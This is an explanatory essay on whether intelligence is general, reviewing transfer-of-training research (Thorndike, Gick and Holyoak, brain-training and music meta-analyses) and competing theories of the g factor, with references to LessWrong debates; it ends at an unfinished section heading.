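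Or it could mean that the winner has a method that works on many kinds of problem, including new ones. Yudkowsky seems to have meant something closer to this, since he wrote that every rule is "up for grabs, except the rule of winning". A person who follows this advice drops any way of thinking that keeps failing and looks for a better one, which no bacterium can do. That should give her general competence, so on this reading the slogan is a form of the transfer test.

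Judging by results is therefore compatible with the transfer test, because Ben's three weeks at the customs desk are also a result. The important choice is which results to count. A manager who is filling only Chloe's four jobs needs only her four reviews.

### The retreat from the slogan

A method that won everywhere might contain very little advice. *If rationality is purely winning there is a minimal shared art*, another LessWrong post, looks for situations in which each of twelve virtues that Yudkowsky recommended for thinking well would be harmful or useless. Curiosity can lead someone to try a poisonous berry. Simplicity makes a person predictable to an opponent. Gathering data takes time and energy that a starving farmer can't spare. The post raises the question of what advice could help both that farmer and someone trying to work out the effects of AI. It compares winning to fitness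 in evolution, since ants and birds are both fit but ants would have nothing useful to teach birds about fitness.

A reader replied that the virtues concern how people form beliefs, not how they behave. Simplicity, for example, means preferring simple explanations, and someone who does that can still act unpredictably. This answers several of the examples but not the farmer, because careful thought takes time and effort and sometimes isn't worth it. Still, a method can be valuable without being the best one in every domain, and checking beliefs against evidence is useful in a great many.

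*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, keeps more of the slogan. Raemon agrees that rational people should win, but points out that people often win by copying their neighbours and working hard. The post defines rationality more narrowly, as the study and skill of finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. Raemon also warns against using success in life to judge whether training in rationality works, because the results come slowly and depend heavily on chance. Life as a whole therefore doesn't provide the quick feedback that Muehlhauser valued in running a business.

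According to Raemon, explicit reasoning matters most when information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate. Raemon's main example is the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when scientists hadn't reached a consensus and most people were slow to react. Raemon thinks the LessWrong community handled the first months well but then stayed in strict lockdown for too long. One member's impression, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that explicit reasoning helped.

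One reader objected that rationality can never be the wrong tool, because deciding whether to reason or to copy the neighbours is itself a use of it. Raemon accepts that such decisions count as rationality, but doubts that studying how to make them is always worthwhile. In one of Raemon's examples, a would-be doctor in the distant past notices that the local shaman's arguments make no sense, reasons about medicine from first principles instead, and invents bloodletting. The shaman can't explain his remedies, but some of them work because generations of healers found them by trial and error, so patients would be better off with him even though the doctor reasons better.

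## Whether training in one domain improves another

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether practice in one domain makes people better at another. The three views of intelligence differ on what to expect. If people have a general ability to carry skill over, training should help them at least a little in domains they never practised. If all success is specialised, training should help with a new task only where it overlaps with the old one. People who count only results can accept either finding, but if transfer is rare, a company that wants more clerks like Chloe has to pay for a separate course for every job.

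These experiments compare groups, so they can show whether a course in invoicing makes the average clerk better at customs forms, but not whether Ben learns faster than Ana for reasons unrelated to any course. General competence might exist even if it can't be taught.

### Guessing the size of paper shapes

Around 1900 many schools taught Latin and geometry in the belief that they strengthened the mind as a whole. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea on a much smaller scale in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres, with a card of three sample squares in front of them. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they repeated the first test without checking their answers.

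The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before it, so a figure above 100 means the person got worse.

| Person | Rectangles like those in training | Other shapes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J.W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | about 26 | 118 |
| E.B. | 42 | 75 |

On triangles, circles and irregular shapes, four people improved and two got worse. Relative to where they had started, everyone except Be. did better on the rectangles than on the other shapes. By the end of training, E.B.'s average error was 0.4 square centimetres when checking each answer. Without checking, it was 4.1 on similar rectangles and 7.9 on other shapes.

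The study had only six participants and no untrained group for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from taking the same test twice, in which case there was even less transfer than the table suggests.

The second part of *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, published later the same year, describes similar experiments with weights and lines. W. practised on lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until his total error fell to 22 per cent of its first-round level. On lines of 6 to 12 inches, his total error rose from 7.5 inches to 11. But after he practised on a set of weights of 40 to 120 grams, his average error in guessing the weights of objects such as a cup and a pack of cards fell from 47 grams to 18. T. practised twice as much with the weights and improved only from 22.6 grams to 19.9.

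Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where the two tasks have "identical elements". When estimating areas, one subject, Be., seems to have noticed a tendency to err in one direction and allowed for it, a habit that works for any shape. Another subject, N., began with little idea of how big a square centimetre is, and her guesses for four small shapes were wrong by an average of 22.7. After she looked at some sample areas for two minutes, her error fell to 8.8, and twenty-eight rounds of practice with rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0. Most of what she could carry over to new shapes was a sense of the unit, which she gained with hardly any training.

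They went on to describe the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". This is close to the view that all success is specialised, and people's guesses about pieces of paper are weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the theory of common elements, as psychologists now call it, sensibly predicts that the more two tasks have in common, the more transfer there will be.

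The theory's weakness is that almost anything can count as an element. Allowing for one's own bias, for example, helps in estimating budgets and journey times as well as areas. If such abstract habits count as elements, the theory permits far transfer. And if a psychologist looks for the shared element only after finding transfer, the theory can't be proved wrong. Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided this problem in the 1980s by describing computer text editors as lists of if-then rules. They could then count the rules that two editors shared and predict how much time someone who knew one would save in learning the other.

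### The fortress and the tumour

Two problems can have the same solution but nothing in common on the surface. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used one such problem, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The best answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

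Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all with mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

In the first experiment, Gick and Holyoak told the ten students who had read the story to use it as a hint. All ten proposed the converging rays, while none of the ten students who had read no story did. People can therefore apply a military solution to a medical problem if they know that they should.

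Students will also carry over a bad solution. Another ten students read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested cutting a way to the tumour or putting a tube through the stomach wall, even though the puzzle rules out an operation. In the other groups, 43 per cent made this kind of suggestion.

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, far fewer people succeeded when they were not told to use the story. Pedone (2001) gives typical figures.

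| Condition | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | About 10% |
| Story, but no hint to use it | About 30% |
| Story, then a hint to use it | About 80% in total |

The story alone added 20 percentage points, and the hint added another 50. So most of the people who could use the story didn't notice that it was relevant, although they had just read it. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because in one experiment students who had memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones could still use it when prompted.

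The theory of common elements has trouble explaining why the hint helps. The hint more than doubles the success rate without changing what the story and the puzzle have in common. Transfer must therefore depend on what a person notices as well as on what the tasks share.

People more often notice that a solution carries over when the problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use one example as a guide to another, but do so much less often when the problems come from different domains and look different. Comparing cases may help. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people who had read two stories with the same solution were more likely to apply it to the tumour problem unprompted, presumably because comparing the stories drew attention to what they had in common. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) could not reproduce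 this when the setting changed between the stories and the tumour problem.

### Brain training

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that practising a demanding memory task raised people's scores on reasoning tests they had not practised. If right, this would be a clear and useful case of far transfer. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, matters in almost every kind of mental work. Many similar experiments followed, and brain training became a large industry.

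Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), combined the results in a second-order meta-analysis. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, and a second-order one averages the results of several meta-analyses. Theirs covered 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people, who had trained their working memory, played video games (some involving physical exercise), or taken music or chess lessons.

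They measured how much more the trained group improved than the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.30 would put the average trained person ahead of about 62 per cent of untrained people. An effect of 0.12, or just under two IQ points, would put that person ahead of about 55 per cent.

| Studies included | Near transfer, from memory training to memory tests | Far transfer, all kinds of training |
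|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only those with an active control group | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control group, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

An active control group does a different demanding activity, so its members also expect to improve and try hard on the second test. If the control group does nothing, part of the apparent benefit of training may be a placebo effect. Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish results that show a benefit. In small studies, only large effects stand out from chance, so the small studies that get published tend to overestimate the benefit. To correct for this, Sala and colleagues looked at how the reported effect shrinks as studies become more precise, and estimated the effect in a perfectly precise study.

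The studies were small, typically with about 20 people per group. That is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, but detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group.

The final figure of exactly zero looks more precise than it is. When the correction gave no clear sign of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. They admit that choosing between corrections is partly arbitrary. But the choice makes little difference here, because the far-transfer effect in studies with active control groups was only 0.04 before any correction. When they combined all those studies in one ordinary meta-analysis, the average was 0.03, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.07, the top of which is only about one IQ point.

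They also found no sign that some kinds of training work better than others. Forty-eight researchers had argued in a 2019 paper that every programme is different and will have different effects. Gobet and Sala reply that results can vary a great deal by chance. They cite 30 simulated studies based on a true correlation of 0.33. Their correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and a reader could easily have invented reasons for the differences.

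This is a fair warning, but chance can also hide real differences. Only three of the chess studies had an active control group. Their average effect was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.25, so a useful benefit from chess remains possible. The evidence against working-memory training is much stronger because it comes from 70 samples with active control groups.

Near transfer held up in every age group and was largest in children. But Sala and colleagues suspect that people learn tricks for a certain type of memory test without improving their memory itself. The student who remembered digits as running times had done something similar. If working memory had improved, we would expect people to reason better too, and they didn't.

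Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". The training in their data usually lasts weeks or months, much less time than schooling. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. Sala and colleagues cite this work and call the effect small, but it is not small if it adds up over several years. Some of the gain may be near transfer, though, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which many IQ tests include.

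People may still have general competence despite these results. Sala and colleagues think that some people excel in several domains because they take in and process information better and faster than most. That would explain Ben's success at the customs desk, but chess lessons would not give Ana the same advantage.

### The dispute about music

Music lessons are the most plausible exception. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet covered 54 studies of children aged 3 to 16. The average effect of music lessons on other mental and school skills was 0.18, but in studies with an active control group it was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

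Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, re-examined the same data and objected to some of the control groups. In 18 of the comparisons, the control children practised working with the sounds of words, and the researchers then tested both groups on the sounds of words. Two more comparisons set music lessons against reading lessons on a reading test, and one set them against art lessons on a test of visual form. The children who learned music needed far transfer to match the control group's near transfer, so finding no difference between the groups doesn't mean that music had no effect.

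Without those 21 comparisons, the average effect for the remaining studies was 0.21. Bigand and Tillmann then removed results from studies that hadn't tested the children beforehand, along with seven results that distorted the average, and got 0.23. They report two other recent meta-analyses with effects of 0.26 and 0.28.

Bigand and Tillmann's objection to the control groups is a good one, but it doesn't rule out a placebo effect. The figure of 0.23 combines studies that had active control groups with studies that didn't. They found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of study, but that doesn't show that the two kinds agree. They also suggest that music can compete with language training, since the music groups did only slightly worse in the 21 unfair comparisons. The difference was −0.13, with a margin of error from −0.35 to 0.10, so the music groups could have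 done much worse.

The averages also depend on which results each researcher counts. For one study, the meta-analysis with the 0.28 average included six results between 0.37 and 0.78, while Sala and Gobet included a single result of 0.19. For another study, which had found no benefit, Sala and Gobet included all 26 results and the other meta-analysis included only ten. Because the effects are so small, these choices can determine whether music training appears to improve other skills.

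If the effect size of 0.23 is right, music lessons would move an average child from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59 per cent of it. Bigand and Tillmann argue that this is worthwhile for something cheap that children enjoy anyway. They do not claim that music causes the gain, and they call for better experiments. They are probably right that the second-order result for music should be re-examined, since it drew on earlier studies with the same kind of control group. Their argument does not affect the results for working-memory training.

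### Teaching general rules

Most of these programmes are designed to strengthen a mental capacity in the hope that the benefits will spread. Another approach is to teach a rule that applies in many domains. In a study published in 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested the reasoning of graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their courses and again two years later.

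Some of the questions were about everyday life. An example might be why the best new player in a sports league usually does worse in his second season. Many people say that success has gone to his head. A statistical answer is that the best performance of the year is usually partly due to luck, which is unlikely to be as good the next season.

The psychologists' scores on statistics and research methods rose by about 70 per cent and the medical students' by about 25 per cent, while the lawyers and chemists hardly improved. On questions about "if" and "only if", the psychologists, medical students and lawyers all improved, but the chemists didn't. These differences make sense, because psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, and lawyers with conditions in contracts and statutes. Chemists, by contrast, can usually repeat an experiment under the same conditions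 and get the same result.

The students chose their own subjects, so those who took psychology may have been more ready to learn this sort of reasoning. But the four groups had similar scores at the start, and general mental growth would have helped the chemists too. The study is fairly good evidence that people can apply a rule from their training to ordinary life.

People taking a reasoning test know that they should reason carefully, which could act as a hint. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett avoided this problem in 1986 by telephoning students on a statistics course, apparently for a survey about sport, either at the beginning or near the end of term. Students who had nearly finished the course gave statistical explanations more often on some of the questions, though nobody had mentioned the course.

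This is consistent with the theory of common elements, because the course and the sports question share the statistical rule. It also shows that two domains can share an element without looking alike. How far training transfers therefore depends partly on what it teaches. Unlike the tariff code, which applies only to customs, the principle that small samples are unreliable applies to medicine, sport and hiring.

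### Performing or learning

The intelligence researcher Douglas Detterman reviewed the evidence in 1993 and concluded that significant transfer is rare and explains very little of what people do. He objected that in many experiments reported as showing transfer, the researchers practically told people to use what they had just learned. In his view, someone who solves the tumour puzzle after a hint is following instructions. He advised teachers to teach people exactly what they need to know, rather than teach something else and hope they work out the rest.

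His point about hints is right if the question is whether people transfer skill unprompted, but it is less convincing as an account of what they can do. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, students given the hint knew which story to use, but they still had to work out that the army corresponds to the rays and the roads to paths through the body.

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied in 1999 that researchers like Detterman were testing for the wrong thing. In the usual experiment, which tests what we call direct transfer, people have to solve a new problem alone, with no books, feedback or second attempt. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving" because people are shut off from outside information, like a sequestered jury. They proposed testing "preparation for future learning", or faster learning in our terms, by giving people something to learn from and seeing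 who learns more.

Thorndike and Woodworth had noted the same gap in 1901. They said that they had tested ability, and that training which failed to improve someone's ability at a second task might still help him improve at it faster. J.W., who got worse at judging triangles, might have overtaken an untrained person after an hour's practice, but nobody tested this.

Bransford and Schwartz describe an experiment in which students prepared for a lecture on memory. Some analysed data from classic experiments and looked for patterns, while others summarised a chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard the lecture. About a week later, the students who had analysed the data were much better at predicting the outcome of a new experiment. A third group analysed the data but never heard the lecture, and they did badly. If the researchers had tested only that group, they would have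 concluded that analysing data teaches students very little, and missed that it helped students learn from the lecture.

The clearest demonstration is an older experiment on monkeys, which the psychologist Harry Harlow described in 1949. A monkey had to choose between two objects, one of which always had food under it. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced the objects with a new pair, and he repeated this for more than 300 pairs. The monkeys learned the early pairs slowly, by trial and error, and their second choice was not much better than a guess. By the end, more than 95 per cent of their second choices were correct. They had learned to stay with the first object if it had food under it and to switch if it didn't.

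The monkeys' first choice with each new pair was still a guess, because nothing about two new objects shows where the food is. An experimenter who recorded only first choices would have found no transfer, however many pairs the monkeys had seen. Like Ben, they started with no advantage but learned much faster.

Harlow's pairs were all problems of the same kind, though, and the lecture covered the same subject as the data students had analysed. Both experiments show that a test of direct transfer can miss real benefits, but not that those benefits reach distant domains, which is what Detterman doubted.

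Learning to learn faster can also take more trials than it saves. Harlow's monkeys made several thousand choices to save a few trials on each new pair. That training is worthwhile for a monkey that will face hundreds more pairs, but not for one that will face only three.

Bransford and Schwartz's argument is only a limited defense of brain training. Sala and colleagues used only scores from immediately after the training, so their average is little evidence of how fast people learned afterward. But brain training was supposed to improve working memory, and that should raise scores on a reasoning test right away.

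Ru-Yuan Zhang and colleagues did measure how fast people learned, in a 2021 study. Participants played either fast action video games or slower games for many hours, then practised two new tasks, one in visual perception and one in working memory. The action players improved faster on both. This is the sort of experiment that Bransford and Schwartz wanted, and it needs repeating with larger groups. Both the games and the new tasks were on a screen and demanded close attention, so we can't tell whether the players would learn customs forms any faster.

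## Whether one general ability lies behind many skills

Practising one mental skill does little to improve others, but people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at the rest. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at picturing how an object would look from another side. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

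Psychologists use correlation to measure how closely two skills are linked. The correlation is 1 if the score on one predicts the score on the other perfectly, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. Verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American test for college applicants, correlate at 0.72. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a blog post, compares this with the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

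Physical strength also shows why the two findings don't conflict. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, because age, health and hormones affect every muscle. But someone who exercises only their arms won't get much stronger legs. The correlation describes differences between people, while training studies measure change within a person.

We can't infer from a correlation between two skills whether practising one improves the other. Suppose a class takes tests of memory and vocabulary, and the scores correlate at 0.5. All the pupils then practise the memory test and gain ten points each, while their vocabulary scores stay the same. The practice didn't transfer to vocabulary, but the correlation is still 0.5 because the pupils' positions relative to one another haven't changed on either test.

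### How psychologists extract the general factor

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying dimensions. Spearman's version has one such dimension, the general factor, or *g*. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.48 with mental rotation, and arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with mental rotation. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the third gives the square of its loading. The result is 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for mental rotation.

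The squared loading is also the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. This is typical of real tests. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40 and 50 per cent, and Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give a range of 40 to 60 per cent. The rest comes from narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, from influences specific to each test, and from measurement error.

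Factor analysis can extract a general factor from any set of tests whose correlations are all positive. This follows from algebra, so finding a general factor doesn't show that people have a general ability. Researchers still need to explain why the correlations are positive.

One clue is that *g* is statistically almost the same as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on existing knowledge or skills. The two correlate at 0.93 or higher in the studies that Kovacs and Conway review. Psychologists often test fluid reasoning with patterns of abstract shapes, where the person has to work out a rule to find the missing piece. These puzzles are a short transfer test for people who haven't practised them.

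### A common cause

Spearman thought the tests correlate because they all depend on one thing, which he called mental energy. Later researchers have proposed the speed of mental operations, the size of the brain or the efficiency of its nerve cells, but none of these explains enough. The condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects distant regions, is a promising candidate, but it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in *g*.

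Kovacs and Conway think brain injuries are evidence against a single general ability. Some injuries damage spatial skills and leave verbal skills intact, while others do the reverse. If people used the same ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, no injury could ruin only one of them. Kovacs and Conway also point to the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores on some tests of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by two or three points in half a century. A rise in one general ability should have raised all of these scores.

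Defenders of *g* reply that injuries and rising scores affect narrower abilities. The reply works better if *g* is a property of the whole brain than if it is an ability people use. Houses with a higher voltage have brighter lamps in every room, but a broken bulb darkens only one. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, took this sort of view. He denied that *g* is a mental process and thought it might reflect the speed of mental operations. Injuries are strong evidence against a single organ of intelligence but weaker evidence against a common cause of this kind.

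### Many processes that overlap

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, so a person's level on one doesn't predict their level on any other. Each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 60.

A process in the first test has a 60 per cent chance of being in the second as well, so the two tests share 36 processes on average. If each process varies between people by the same amount, which we can call one unit of variance, then each test has a variance of 60. Only the 36 shared processes make the two scores vary together. The correlation is therefore

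36 ÷ 60 = 0.6

Two tests that each use 60 of the same 100 processes must share at least 20, so no pair of tests can correlate at less than 0.33. If we gave people ten of these tests, factor analysis would find a general factor that accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation. Yet the chance that a given process is in all ten tests is only 0.6 per cent, so the ten tests probably wouldn't have a single process in common.

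Statisticians have since shown that test scores alone can't distinguish Thomson's explanation from a common cause. But his explanation requires each test to use a large part of the mind. If each test drew on only 10 of the 100 processes, the average correlation would be 0.1.

Thomson's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the training studies. If practising one test improved all 60 of its processes equally, 36 of them would also help on the second test, and 60 per cent of the gain should carry over, but almost none does. Someone who accepts Thomson's explanation therefore has to suspect, as Sala and colleagues do, that practice mainly teaches tricks for a particular test.

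Kovacs and Conway's theory is a modern version of Thomson's. They think tests overlap mainly in executive processes, which keep attention on the task and shut out distractions. These processes act as a bottleneck, because verbal skill can't make up for a lapse of attention. Suppose Dan and Eve would both answer 90 per cent of verbal questions and 60 per cent of spatial ones correctly if they were paying attention. Dan pays attention to half the questions, so he gets 45 and 30 per cent right. Eve pays attention to 95 per cent, so she gets about 86 and 57 per cent right. Eve does better on both tests, although their verbal and spatial skills are the same.

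The bottleneck explains two findings that a simple common cause doesn't. First, tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Most of these people can keep their attention on any test, so their scores differ mainly because of their verbal, spatial and other specific skills. Second, a person's worst performance is more closely related to *g* than their best. In one study of reaction times, the slowest responses correlated with *g* almost twice as strongly as the fastest, which makes sense if lapses of attention cause the slow responses.

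But the theory is vague about what the executive processes are, and Conway and colleagues admit that it treated them as a black box. When they reanalysed data from about 1,400 people, they found that their simulation did not match a leading model of how executive processes are related. They blame this largely on problems with the methods of earlier studies. They may be right, but better data are needed to confirm it.

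If Kovacs and Conway are right, *g* is a summary of several abilities and not their cause. They compare it to socio-economic status, which combines income, education and social standing. A woman's degree is part of what gives her high socio-economic status, so it would be odd to say that she has the degree because of that status.

### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation comes from ecology. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes an imagined survey of lakes. Lakes with clean water also tend to have more kinds of fish and plants, so a factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality. This factor wouldn't need one hidden cause, because the parts of a lake affect each other.

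Mental abilities may strengthen one another as a child grows up. Better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. Language and reasoning also help each other.

Van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea, called mutualism, into a simulation of 1,000 people with 16 mental processes each. Every process starts close to zero and grows towards a limit set by its own resources, such as the size of the brain region it depends on. It can grow beyond that limit with support from the other processes. It stops growing when

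final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other 15 final levels)

The limits average 3. With mutual support, the processes reach an average of 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12.

| Are a person's limits correlated? | Do the processes support one another? | Correlation between final levels |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | About 0 |
| Yes, at 0.5 | No | About 0.5 |
| No | Yes | About 0.5 |

The second row represents a common cause and the third represents mutualism. A model with a single general factor fits both sets of scores well, although the third simulation included no general ability. In that simulation, one person may do well because of a high limit on memory and another because of a high limit on language, yet both could have the same general score.

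With these settings, mutualism predicts only a little far transfer, even though improving one ability helps the others. Suppose training permanently raises one process by 6 points. Each of the other 15 then gets 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points of direct support. They also support each other, which eventually brings the gain for each to 1 point, because 0.3 + 0.05 × 14 × 1 = 1. So each of them gains only a sixth as much as the trained process, although the processes correlate at about 0.5.

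In training studies with active control groups, a sixth of the memory gain is 0.04 standard deviations, which happens to equal the uncorrected far-transfer effect in such studies. The match is weak evidence, because the simulation's settings are arbitrary and the simulated support builds up as a child develops, whereas researchers usually test people straight after training. But the simulation does show that a strong correlation and very weak transfer can occur together even if abilities help one another.

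Mutualism also fits test scores from small children. Scores from the first three years of life barely correlate with scores at 18, and the correlation rises steadily as children are tested at later ages. In the simulation, a person's starting levels have no effect on the final levels, which depend on the limits and on mutual support.

All three explanations could be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that brain size and mental speed matter, and deny only that explaining the correlations requires a single general ability.

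### General ability in experts

If *g* reflects how well people handle new problems, it should matter most to beginners. Experts have met most of the problems in their domain before, so their knowledge might make general ability unnecessary. Garry Kasparov, for example, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is in the top 1 per cent but probably lower than the scores of some university professors.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, looked for studies that tested whether the effect of mental ability shrinks as skill grows. They found 15, in domains such as chess, music, surgery and flying. The effect shrank in three studies and did not shrink in ten, while the other two had mixed or unclear results.

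Most of the studies were too small to settle the question, though a clear majority appear to count against the idea. In one, spatial ability correlated at 0.56 with surgical skill among 27 dental students, but not significantly among 12 trainee surgeons or 8 experienced ones. With such small groups, the difference between students and surgeons wouldn't have been significant even if the correlation among the surgeons had been exactly zero, so the study counts as one of the ten.

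A meta-analysis of 19 chess studies found that mental ability correlated with chess skill at 0.22 on average. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. But nearly all the unranked players were children or teenagers, nearly all the ranked players were adults, and the studies measured the two groups' skill differently. We can't tell whether expertise or one of these other differences weakened the correlation among ranked players.

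Better evidence comes from the American armed forces, which gave 10,088 people in 31 jobs a practical test of their work. Hambrick and colleagues compared the results with each person's score on an entrance test of verbal and mathematical ability.

| Time in the job | Correlation between ability and performance |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 0.34 |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.21 |
| 2 to 3 years | 0.19 |
| More than 3 years | 0.22 |

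Ability mattered less after the first year, but its importance then stopped declining. In a separate dataset of civilian workers, ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among people who had done the same job for more than ten years. General ability therefore seems to help most while people are learning a job and to keep helping a little long afterwards.

Knowledge and practice usually matter more than general ability. In one study of pianists, practice accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in sight-reading skill, and working memory for a further 7 per cent. But such comparisons can underestimate general ability, because people with more of it tend to learn more. Among soldiers, entrance test scores correlated at 0.46 with job knowledge. If Ben knows more about customs than Ana after a year because he learns faster, a study that attributes his performance only to his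 knowledge will miss part of the effect of his ability.

### General factors in other animals

Mice have something like a general factor too. In 2003 Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, which included finding their way through water and learning to avoid a bright light. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. These tasks are more relevant to transfer than most tests of people because they measure how fast the animals learned rather than what they already knew.

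In a 2017 review of this kind of research, Judith Burkart and her colleagues concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to check whether the general factor measures it, especially in primates. A bold or healthy animal may do better on every task because it is more willing to explore. Results for chimpanzees also conflict. One large study found no general factor, but a later study using much the same tests found one.

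Differences between species are separate from differences within a species. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* says that chimps are smarter than cows, and cows smarter than frogs, across a wide range of tasks. That could be true even if all frogs were equally clever, in which case there would be no general factor among frogs.

### One mechanism or a well-stocked collection?

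Skills can share a general factor without adding up to general competence. In a box of old pocket calculators, some with fresh batteries and some with nearly flat ones, the calculators that are quick at addition would also be quick at square roots. Their speeds would have a strong general factor, but none of them could do anything except arithmetic. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, calls *g* a misnomer because *g* shows that various human abilities are correlated, not that people can do well in every domain.

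A mind can also be general without a general factor. Kovacs and Conway point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would have no *g*, because *g* exists only where people differ. The general factor has a narrower use in helping to predict how someone who learns one job quickly will do in another.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, another LessWrong post, starts from Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence and considers two possibilities for what makes a mind general. General intelligence is "compact" if a single method can do well in all the domains that matter in the real world, in which case getting better in one domain should help in most others. Otherwise, a general mind has to be an ensemble of many narrow methods, and becoming good at everything requires learning each domain separately.

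The post argues that the human brain is an ensemble of specialised parts. Some brain injuries leave people able to recognise objects but not faces, and a much rarer kind leaves them able to recognise faces but not objects. Face recognition itself becomes more specialised in infancy. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. When adults practise chess or the piano, their brains develop special circuits for that skill.

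Some evidence does support a general ability. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision is used for other tasks, such as reading braille. The post accepts that this may be a sign of a universal ability to learn, and suggests that the general part of human ability is a procedure for building narrow skills.

One reader objected that this makes three kinds of mind, not two. A mind might use one process for everything, build a special process for each new kind of task, or have a fixed stock of special processes and no good way to add to it. The reader thought people were a mixture of the last two, and that for many purposes the important question is whether a mind can go beyond its stock. The transfer test is a way to find out, because a mind with a fixed stock will fail at a task far enough from anything in it, while a mind that can build new skills will learn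 the task, perhaps slowly at first.

People may differ in how well they build skills, while practice improves only the skill they are building. This would explain why abilities correlate highly across domains even though skills transfer little between them. The patterns a chess player learns don't help him in Go, even if he learned them through a general process. If someone did get better at building skills in general, we would expect them to learn faster in new domains rather than succeed immediately.

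A large collection of specialists may not make this procedure unnecessary. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* says that connecting specialists could perhaps make a good generalist, but that they probably would not work well together. In its invented example, one specialist scores 100 out of 100 for social skill and 5 for spatial skill, and another scores the reverse. If they are hard to connect, the pair might score only 21 for each skill.

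A reader of the post illustrated the difficulty with Columbus planning his voyage. He had to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. A specialist in each task could tell him how to do it well, but not how much of one task to give up for another. Somebody also has to notice when a problem falls outside every specialist's field. Chloe doesn't need this skill at the freight company, because her manager decides which desk to assign her to and when to pay for another course.

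## Judging people by how they do outside their field

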